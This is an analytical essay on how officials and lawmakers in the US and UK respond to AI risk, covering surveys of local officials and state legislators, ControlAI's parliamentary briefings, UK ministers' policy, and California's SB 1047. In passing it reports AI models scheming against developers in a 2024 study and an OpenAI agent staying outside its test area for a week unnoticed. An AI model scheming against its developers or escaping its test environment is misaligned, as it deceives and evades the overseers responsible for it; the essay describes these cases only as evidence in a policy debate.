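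CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local and state officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It got 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 from a new sample in 2023. About 57% of respondents were Republicans or leaned that way, and 36% were Democrats. The places they governed were somewhat bigger, better educated and more Democratic than average. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risk, paid for the data collection.

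| Local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Agreed, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| Agreed, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected that effect to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Changes of this size in samples of about 500 are very unlikely to be due to chance, but ChatGPT may not have caused all of them. The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, during the second wave, and newspapers carried many warnings about AI that spring. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

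The gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. Agreement could rise less among Democrats, since three-quarters of them already agreed in 2022. In a regression that used the full five-point scale and adjusted for other differences, Republicans' shift was not significantly larger than Democrats', so the narrowing is likely but not certain.

### What local officials expected

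Hatz and colleagues asked officials how they expected AI to affect 17 things between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. Majorities also expected weaker data security (64%), a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). Majorities expected benefits only for innovation (62%) and for local transport and infrastructure (51%).

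These harms are very different from the ones that safety specialists stress, such as AI-assisted pathogens and loss of control. But the survey's list didn't include either of those, or extinction, so it can't show that local officials thought such outcomes unlikely. It shows only that they expected many other harms. The closest item was great-power war, for which about a quarter of officials answered "don't know".

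Local officials' concerns are much closer to those of AI researchers in general, who ranked false information first among the concerns in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Calling these answers fears also slightly overstates them, because an official who expects more surveillance may welcome it. Some probably did, since more of the officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one.

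The 72% support for rules to make deployed AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" also needs careful interpretation. Each official saw only five of the 15 proposed policies, so only about a third of the 1,028 respondents were asked about this one. Stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation (76%) had more support, and officials did not have to choose between the policies.

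### Gloomier than the researchers

Surveys suggest that local officials are more pessimistic than AI researchers about AI's overall effect, contrary to the common picture of worried experts trying to alarm complacent politicians. In 2023, 55% of local officials expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, whereas only 9% of the researchers in University College London's 2024 survey thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Even in 2022, before ChatGPT, the share of officials who expected a negative effect was almost four times that 9%.

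The questions differed, however. The officials judged AI's effect on the United States over more than 75 years, while the researchers weighed AI's risks against its benefits in general. The surveys were also a year apart. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, is closer in date to the officials' survey and also concerned the distant future, but it assumed machines that outperform people at everything.

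None of these differences seems large enough to explain the gap. Even counting every neutral or unsure official as hopeful brings the total to only 45%, compared with the 87% of researchers who thought the benefits at least balanced the risks. The gap may exist partly because researchers chose to work on AI and know its uses well, while a county commissioner may know it mainly from the news. Age is a less promising explanation. About 70% of the officials who gave a birth year were born in 1965 or earlier, but older officials in the sample were not noticeably more pessimistic about AI's specific effects.

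Officials' overall view of AI worsened much more clearly than their expectations about specific effects. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change between the two years on any of the 17 effects when they counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they treated those answers as missing and estimated them statistically, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about the economy, democracy and misinformation. The simplest explanation is that many views shifted slightly in the same direction.

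This pessimism helps safety researchers less than they might hope. A mayor who thinks AI will be bad for the country because it will spread false stories in her town and put people out of work has no particular reason to want tests for loss of control. Someone who tries to persuade her that AI is dangerous will only be repeating what she already believes.

### Where the parties divide

Local Democratic and Republican officials disagreed more over policy than over AI's likely effects. In 2022, the estimated gaps between the parties were widest on taxes and welfare, which they were arguing about long before AI. The gap was about 1.7 points on a five-point scale for universal basic income, and about 1.3 for both corporate taxes and wage subsidies. It was about 0.6 for rules on safe, robust and fair systems, and there was no statistically significant gap on data privacy.

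State legislators showed a similar pattern. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT. The survey went to all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 replied, or about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. Those who replied were presumably more interested in AI than those who didn't, so the overall results are not very reliable. The differences between the parties are somewhat more useful, though they are based on only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans.

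Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said the benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. The parties were close on this question too, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans calling the risks a major concern.

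Democrats and Republicans agreed less about what role government should play. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight and another 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, which many of IST's respondents thought was badly lacking.

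The parties also differed on particular uses. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed, and one case shows how a sponsor can win votes for a bill by presenting it as the solution to a different problem. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free from bias. Some committee members disputed that racial bias was a problem, so the Republican sponsor began to stress secrecy instead, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature removed the bias requirement, kept a rule giving the public access to the software's documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

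Bail insurers also backed the bill. They lose business when courts use these tools to release people without bail, and their trade association helped to draft and amend the text. A count of votes would show Idaho's legislators united in favour of regulating AI, but it would not show the insurers' support, or that the politicians could agree only once the bill no longer addressed the harm it was first meant to prevent.

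If Jacobson and colleagues are right, new problems not yet associated with either party are easier to agree on than old disputes about race or policing. Loss of control should therefore be easier to agree on, since it has no obvious place in those disputes. But that might last only until someone proposes a regulator with staff and powers, as California legislators did for frontier models in SB 1047. Jacobson and colleagues think agreement between the parties has become harder since 2022, even though the partisan gap among local officials has narrowed. Both can be true because the local officials were agreeing with a very general statement, while the disagreements Jacobson and colleagues describe are mostly about specific tools.

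### Feeling uninformed

More than half of the local officials (52% in Hatz and colleagues' summary, 54% in their results section) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% did. Hatz and colleagues were struck that so much national attention to AI had not made local officials feel better prepared.

Across both years, 64% of the officials agreed that government should regulate AI, while 30% felt informed. At least 34% of the whole sample therefore supported regulation without claiming to know enough to decide on it themselves.

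In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On average, both parties ranked academics second on AI's social and ethical effects, and third on security and on economic competition. The rankings of academics are encouraging for researchers, but they reflect what legislators said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

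### Does expertise move legislators?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that gives some evidence of what officials actually do. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied the theme, stressing either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

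Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar on AI that December, or attended it. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective because the difference is small.

Both figures are relative increases, which can sound bigger than they are. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, expert information would have raised that number to 128 and a story to 134. In either case, more than 860 offices would not have responded.

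Expert information got more attention than a bland introduction and about as much as a story about a wrongful arrest, so the results don't support the view that politicians care only for anecdotes. The ethical theme also got as much attention as the economic one. In their summary for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, which suggests some demand for information where it was scarce. But legislators in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, so the offices with the fewest staff were harder to reach.

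The experiment can't show whether expertise changes minds. An aide may click a link and close the page ten seconds later, and a legislator can attend a webinar and leave with the same opinion. The control message offered nothing about AI to open, so some of the 28% may reflect interest in the topic rather than respect for expertise. None of the emails focused on catastrophe. An email about extinction might have attracted more clicks than one about Robert Williams, or recipients might have dismissed it as science fiction and deleted it.

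Research on other subjects has measured more consequential behaviour. The political scientist Adam Zelizer gave state legislators briefings on pending bills and found that they became more likely to co-sponsor those bills, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). Colleagues who shared an office with them also became more likely to co-sponsor. Co-sponsorship is public, so it is better evidence of influence than a click. A briefing on AI safety might not work as well, particularly if a well-funded industry is briefing the same legislators against the bill.

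One of the Colorado cases that Jacobson and colleagues studied suggests that experts may be able to influence an actual debate. In 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote, with no academic witnesses at its hearings. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the second bill also faced only two opposing witnesses, compared with more than a dozen from insurance and business groups the year before. A comparison of two bills on different subjects can't separate the experts' effect from that of weak opposition.

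### More recent evidence

A March 2026 poll of Ohio's state legislators suggests that familiarity with AI has grown faster than certainty about how to govern it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most respondents now use AI in their legislative work and think it makes them more efficient, but remain unsure how government should regulate it and which level of government should do so. The poll's anonymity may have encouraged honesty, but only 40 of the legislature's 132 members replied, and a sample that small from one state can't show whether the national mood of 2023 has lasted.

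Legislators' activity is easier to track than their opinions. Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, 14 of which became law. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* reports that more than 1,000 were under consideration by 2025. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an AI bill, but that alone can't explain a fivefold rise.

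The most common theme of AI bills in 2025 was government's own use of AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection. This fits the earlier surveys, in which officials worried about surveillance and privacy, and it reflects what states can most easily control. A legislature can tell its own agencies how to use software without a fight over whether it is driving companies away. But bills are a poor measure of priority, because introducing one takes little effort and most never pass. A legislator who proposes a bill on chatbots in state offices may never have thought about catastrophic risk, or may care more about that risk but see no chance of passing a law on it.

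## The UK: members of Parliament and ministers

Much of the evidence on how British lawmakers react to warnings of AI catastrophe comes from ControlAI, a non-profit trying to persuade them that governments should prevent the development of superintelligence. Since late 2024, its staff have been meeting members of the UK's legislatures, telling them why some experts fear human extinction, and asking each member to support a public statement.

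In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes the meetings she held for ControlAI up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the parliamentarians she met were MPs, about as many were peers (members of the unelected House of Lords), and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she later counted 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 42% were with MPs, 35% with peers and 22% with members of the devolved legislatures or their teams. At 14 of the briefings, staff attended without the lawmaker.

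These were meetings, not a survey, and the person recording the reactions had just made the pitch. But she could ask people why they disagreed, which most surveys of politicians don't do.

### What the lawmakers knew

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first batch were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for a simple job such as help with a speech. She doesn't say how she arrived at the figure, so it is best read as "most of them". She attributes their unfamiliarity to lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several MPs and aides told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, but that they rarely heard from anyone about the risks.

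She had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative members to feel different, but party mattered less than personal background, such as a degree in computer science, an interest in environmental agreements or a child working in technology. This fits the American finding that politicians are less divided over a new problem than over what the state should do about it, because ControlAI spent most of each meeting on the problem.

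### What the supporters signed

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had publicly backed the campaign. Parliamentary staff and MPs had told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. The civil servants interviewed before ChatGPT's release had a similar worry, that such language would frighten senior people or make the speaker look foolish.

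The campaign statement is more cautious than that word suggests. It opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk a global priority, and a lawmaker can agree that they did so without sharing their view. Signatories do commit themselves to the next claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last part calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, which Labour MPs' own party had made in its manifesto.

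The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI now does and some supporters have since demanded one. The number of supporters is therefore not a count of lawmakers who want a ban. Supporters can also have quite different aims. The peer Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain depended entirely on American and Chinese models, and said success would include major investment in British AI.

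### How many is 125?

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that lgonza co-wrote. Ahmed still reported "more than 125" at the end of July. In the assessment, the May figure is 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400. The actual total was roughly 1,730, assuming the Lords had about 800 members.

| Legislature | Supporters, May 2026 | Members | Share |
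|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | about 46 | 650 | 7% |
| House of Lords | about 46 | about 800 | 6% |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 32 | 279 | 11% |
| All | 125 | about 1,730 | 7% |

Most of the other 93% never had a briefing, so they haven't rejected the statement, though they may not have been neutral either. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. If everyone received an invitation, García Martínez's 126 direct briefings would mean about 7% had accepted by February 2026. Some of the rest never saw the email, and others presumably saw it and thought the subject was silly. Ministers would not normally sign such a statement whatever they thought, because they have to defend government policy collectively.

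ControlAI's success rate appears to have improved. Andrea says about one in two UK lawmakers now support the campaign after a briefing, and lgonza gives 48.5%. The group may have become more persuasive, or early supporters may have made it safer for colleagues to join. Part of the rise could also come from counting people who took months to decide. If 48.5% of the roughly 160 meetings held by May produced a supporter, briefings would account for about 78 supporters, so nearly 50 others must have signed without a briefing or before one began.

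ControlAI's campaign has gained supporters more slowly since December 2025. It passed 100 that month, after about a year, at a rate of roughly eight a month. It reached 125 in May 2026, at about five a month. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but she was also referring to speeches, newspaper articles and questions to ministers, which may well have increased while signatures slowed.

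The Forum assessment is the closest thing to an outside check, but it isn't independent. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote it, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The assessment discloses these ties. It compares the campaign with eight others and rates it among the fastest in recent British politics. For instance, the climate group Zero Hour took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, or 45 a year, while ControlAI won the support of 125 in 16 months with about three people working on Parliament.

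Their comparison looks less favourable if it counts only MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI and in less time. It had big advantages, since most of the public already agreed with it and Boris Johnson joined within ten days. Speed is also a poor measure of influence. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law. Signing a motion requires little of an MP, but Parliament then passed the law. ControlAI has no comparable result so far, as lgonza acknowledges.

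### Objections from lawmakers

García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting has wasted their time, so her list of objections probably leaves out the harshest ones. But it gives an idea of what a busy politician with no training in AI says on first hearing about the risk of extinction from AI.

Some argued that the heads of technology companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. ControlAI answers that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct, because honest experts can be mistaken and some equally knowledgeable ones disagree. ControlAI's pitch also invites the objection. It involves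 handing lawmakers the list of signatories to the 2023 extinction statement and pointing out the chief executives, so lawmakers can fairly ask what those executives stand to gain.

A parliamentary aide said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", an opinion García Martínez found fairly common. She replies that simple tasks reveal little about where the technology is heading, and gives examples of worrying behaviour, such as a 2024 Apollo Research study in which leading models schemed against their developers during tests. In early 2025 a sceptic could reasonably object that researchers had designed those tests to bring out bad behaviour, but that objection is much weaker now that AI agents have broken into a real company. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, government testers found that the length of cyber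 task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. A lawmaker can accept all this and still doubt the extinction claim, because skilled hacking isn't superintelligence, but poor results on simple tasks aren't a good reason for that doubt.

One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any product that posed unacceptable risks, saying "That is what boards are for!" ControlAI asks in return whether boards always work perfectly, but no regulator does either. A stronger objection is that directors are responsible to their company, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no connection with it. A board also has to know what is happening, and Ahmed reports that OpenAI's agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. Still, the parliamentarian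 wasn't entirely wrong, because companies can stop themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). However, nothing obliges competitors to do the same.

The most serious objection came from people who accepted the danger. They asked how governments that have not managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet could control something as powerful as AI. ControlAI treats this as a reason to act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That argument supports urgency, but it doesn't answer the objection about competence, because starting earlier doesn't make a government better at regulating.

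ControlAI's comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft would have been a stronger argument here. Social media regulators must deal with millions of users posting every minute, but only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so inspectors could examine each model before release, as they do with new drugs. Such inspections work far less well for models that anyone can download. The lawmakers' pessimism is therefore reasonable for AI that has already spread, but less so for the next frontier model.

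Another parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about it. An MP can press a bus company to restore a route but has no similar influence over a laboratory in California. García Martínez has since brought up practical steps earlier in the conversation. One example is an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled in March 2026 with ControlAI's help and 11 co-sponsors from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As of early May the Commons had not considered it.

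### From Bletchley to a missing bill

Ministers have to write the laws that backbenchers, who hold no government post, can call for by signing a statement. Ministers also hear from different people. Lgonza's co-written assessment counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the science department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as the assessment notes, and ControlAI had aimed mainly at backbenchers, but the figures still suggest that ministers heard warnings of extinction much less often than offers of investment.

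British policy since 2023 has combined strong statements about risk with very little binding law. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper set out principles for regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself, to avoid "stifling innovation". In November 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries attending agreed that AI carried substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". They also agreed that they urgently needed to understand those risks better, but they did not agree on any rules.

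Labour promised to go further in its 2024 manifesto, with binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. It repeated the commitment that July in the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws. In January 2025, ministers said they would consult on legislation and give the AI Safety Institute, the testing body launched at Bletchley, its own legal basis.

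In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). These decisions are often read as a retreat from AI safety. But the House of Lords Library notes that the Paris text dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability, so a government worried about loss of control had little to gain from signing it. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute still has one team working on keeping AI systems under control and another on making them follow human intentions.

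The same month, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic. It must be avoided at all costs." ControlAI quotes this to lawmakers as proof that the government shares its concern. But ministers did not begin with the promised bill, which would have been an obvious first step, and this suggests they did not mean "at all costs" literally.

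In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. The Guardian reported that by June ministers had dropped the idea of a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was considering action in particular areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

In Parliament, by contrast, the Lords held two debates on advanced AI in January 2026. The Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened the first by asking how ministers would keep AI controllable in light of the warning from the head of MI5. The second was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to García Martínez, peers repeatedly asked ministers whether they would consider a ban. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had written a few weeks earlier that loss of control "is taken seriously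 by many experts and warrants close attention", but he did not say how seriously the government took it.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan the right to attend cabinet. That raised AI's standing within government, but the update ministers published on their AI work on 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

### Ministers' reasons

Narayan said at Labour's party conference that autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports these remarks and quotes John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position".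 Copyright owners could sue a developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain, but that is different from a ban on training it.

The argument's bigger weakness is that the models that worry people are trained abroad and then used in Britain, which a shortage of British data centres does not prevent. Copyright doesn't help much either. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The government is also working to end the infrastructure shortage, which would remove any protection it gives. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises money for British AI companies and chip design.

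Narayan made a much better case on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), pointing out that companies distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself. The invented minister who thought a national law would remove only a twentieth of the risk reasoned the same way. This reasoning supports an international agreement, which Burnham wants to pursue while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But it doesn't rule out a British law, since a country that can't prevent a model from being built can still set conditions for selling it to hospitals and banks.

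He also argued that laws are useless without people able to enforce them. Parliament's laws to protect children in factories, he said, achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed its first four inspectors. The example is a fair defence of funding experts before writing rules, but those inspectors also had laws to enforce. Without legal powers, inspectors can only request access.

In the same speech Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and there are signs that he meant it. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that ministers were considering how to use an existing cyber security bill to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Days later the government added a clause to that bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would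 let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused.

If that description is accurate, the clause comes closer to the 2024 promise than anything else the government has proposed. Its method also matches Kendall's preference for specific measures. Smith objects that Parliament would have almost no time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models and can't risk putting off the companies that make them. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These delays are a real disadvantage, but the figures don't show how many were due to safety rules. By 1 December the bill had still not become law, and Downing Street's summary that day covered data centres and the reporting of cyber attacks but not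 the testing of AI models.

Ministers also present safety as good for business. The Treasury argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its services can withstand AI-enabled attacks, and that security gives investors confidence. This makes AI safety easier to fund, because it no longer competes with growth. It also favours work that clearly helps the economy, such as protecting power stations from hackers, over work that may not, at least in the short run, such as slowing the development of a frontier model because it might escape control.

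### Testers inside government

British ministers have a large technical staff that doesn't work for an AI company, which many of the American security practitioners said their own government lacked. AISI is a research organisation within the science department. Narayan says it employs more than a hundred technical experts, who test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study ways to keep them under control. It costs about eight times as much as its US counterpart, which receives some $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that the October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million.

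On 30 November 2026 the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a briefing by its two directors. Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a committee of MPs that day. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, also quotes the statement that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It further quotes the statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

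The letter is a better answer to the hype objection than anything ControlAI could offer in early 2025, because it comes from officials who have no AI product to sell and whose staff test the models themselves. But it gives no probability, and "highly uncertain" leaves room for a minister to do a lot or a little.

Burnham's response was the strongest so far from a British prime minister. He said the world was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he proposed:

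- a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair;
- a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 countries to agree in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors";
- access for other countries to AISI's expertise.

The release does not mention a frontier AI bill. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough. He told the committee that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

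It is hard to say what persuaded him. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times, which said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, and a commentator who credited AISI's letter and a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The letter and the attack probably made him feel more urgency, but he had already promised at his party conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham arrived, so its direct influence on him is unclear. Burnham said that whoever carried out the attack had used AI tools, which is misuse, whereas the letter was mainly about a different danger, people losing control of AI.

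For now AISI depends heavily on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told IT Pro that Britain shouldn't need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Ministers have also taken money from firms they may one day have to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to contribute up to £200 million to a new government biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's own contribution.

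## California's SB 1047: researchers, legislators and the governor

California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in August 2024, while British ministers have still not introduced the one they promised that year. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047 a month later, although he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The bill is better evidence of how people act on AI risk than a survey is, because legislators had to vote on it, researchers took sides in public, and the governor had to give written reasons for his decision.

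### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

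Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted version. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

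Critical harm meant one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

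The third item is close to a legal definition of loss of control. The text did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

The attorney general could seek penalties if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the penalties depended on the cost of the computing power used in training. The limit was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing power could owe $20 million and then $60 million, plus any damages. But developers only had to take "reasonable care". The blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that this is the ordinary common-law standard and that it did not require developers to prevent every possible harm.

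### The votes

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. Opposition then grew. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, which would in effect have set a national standard because Congress had passed no equivalent law. OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024).

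Wiener amended the bill in August, largely at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received. Supporters also had little reason to expect an override, since the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

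### Researchers on both sides

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in an open letter that August. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and complained that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies sent Newsom a letter urging him to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure, and they thought companies could feasibly test for these risks. Signatories who still worked at OpenAI were publicly contradicting their employer, which suggests they were sincere. But the letter doesn't show the views of the thousands of employees who didn't sign it.

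Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem". She expected developers to stop sharing their models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, which would leave universities with less to study. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued that the law should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun dismissed the existential risk that motivated the bill as an "illusion".

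Of these three objections, only LeCun's depends on the danger being imaginary. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could still agree with Li about universities or with Ng about applications. The experts' split over SB 1047 is therefore partly about the size of the risk and partly about what a good law would look like.

Researchers on both sides had financial interests in AI. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, and LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away large models. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services, and he gave up his stake after critics objected.

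### The objections and the replies

OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. He told reporters it was a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that would not impede innovation, according to Fortune (2024). A California Assembly committee analysis stated that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. If they did, the extra paperwork would have been modest. But companies could have been taken to court for failing to do what they had previously only promised.

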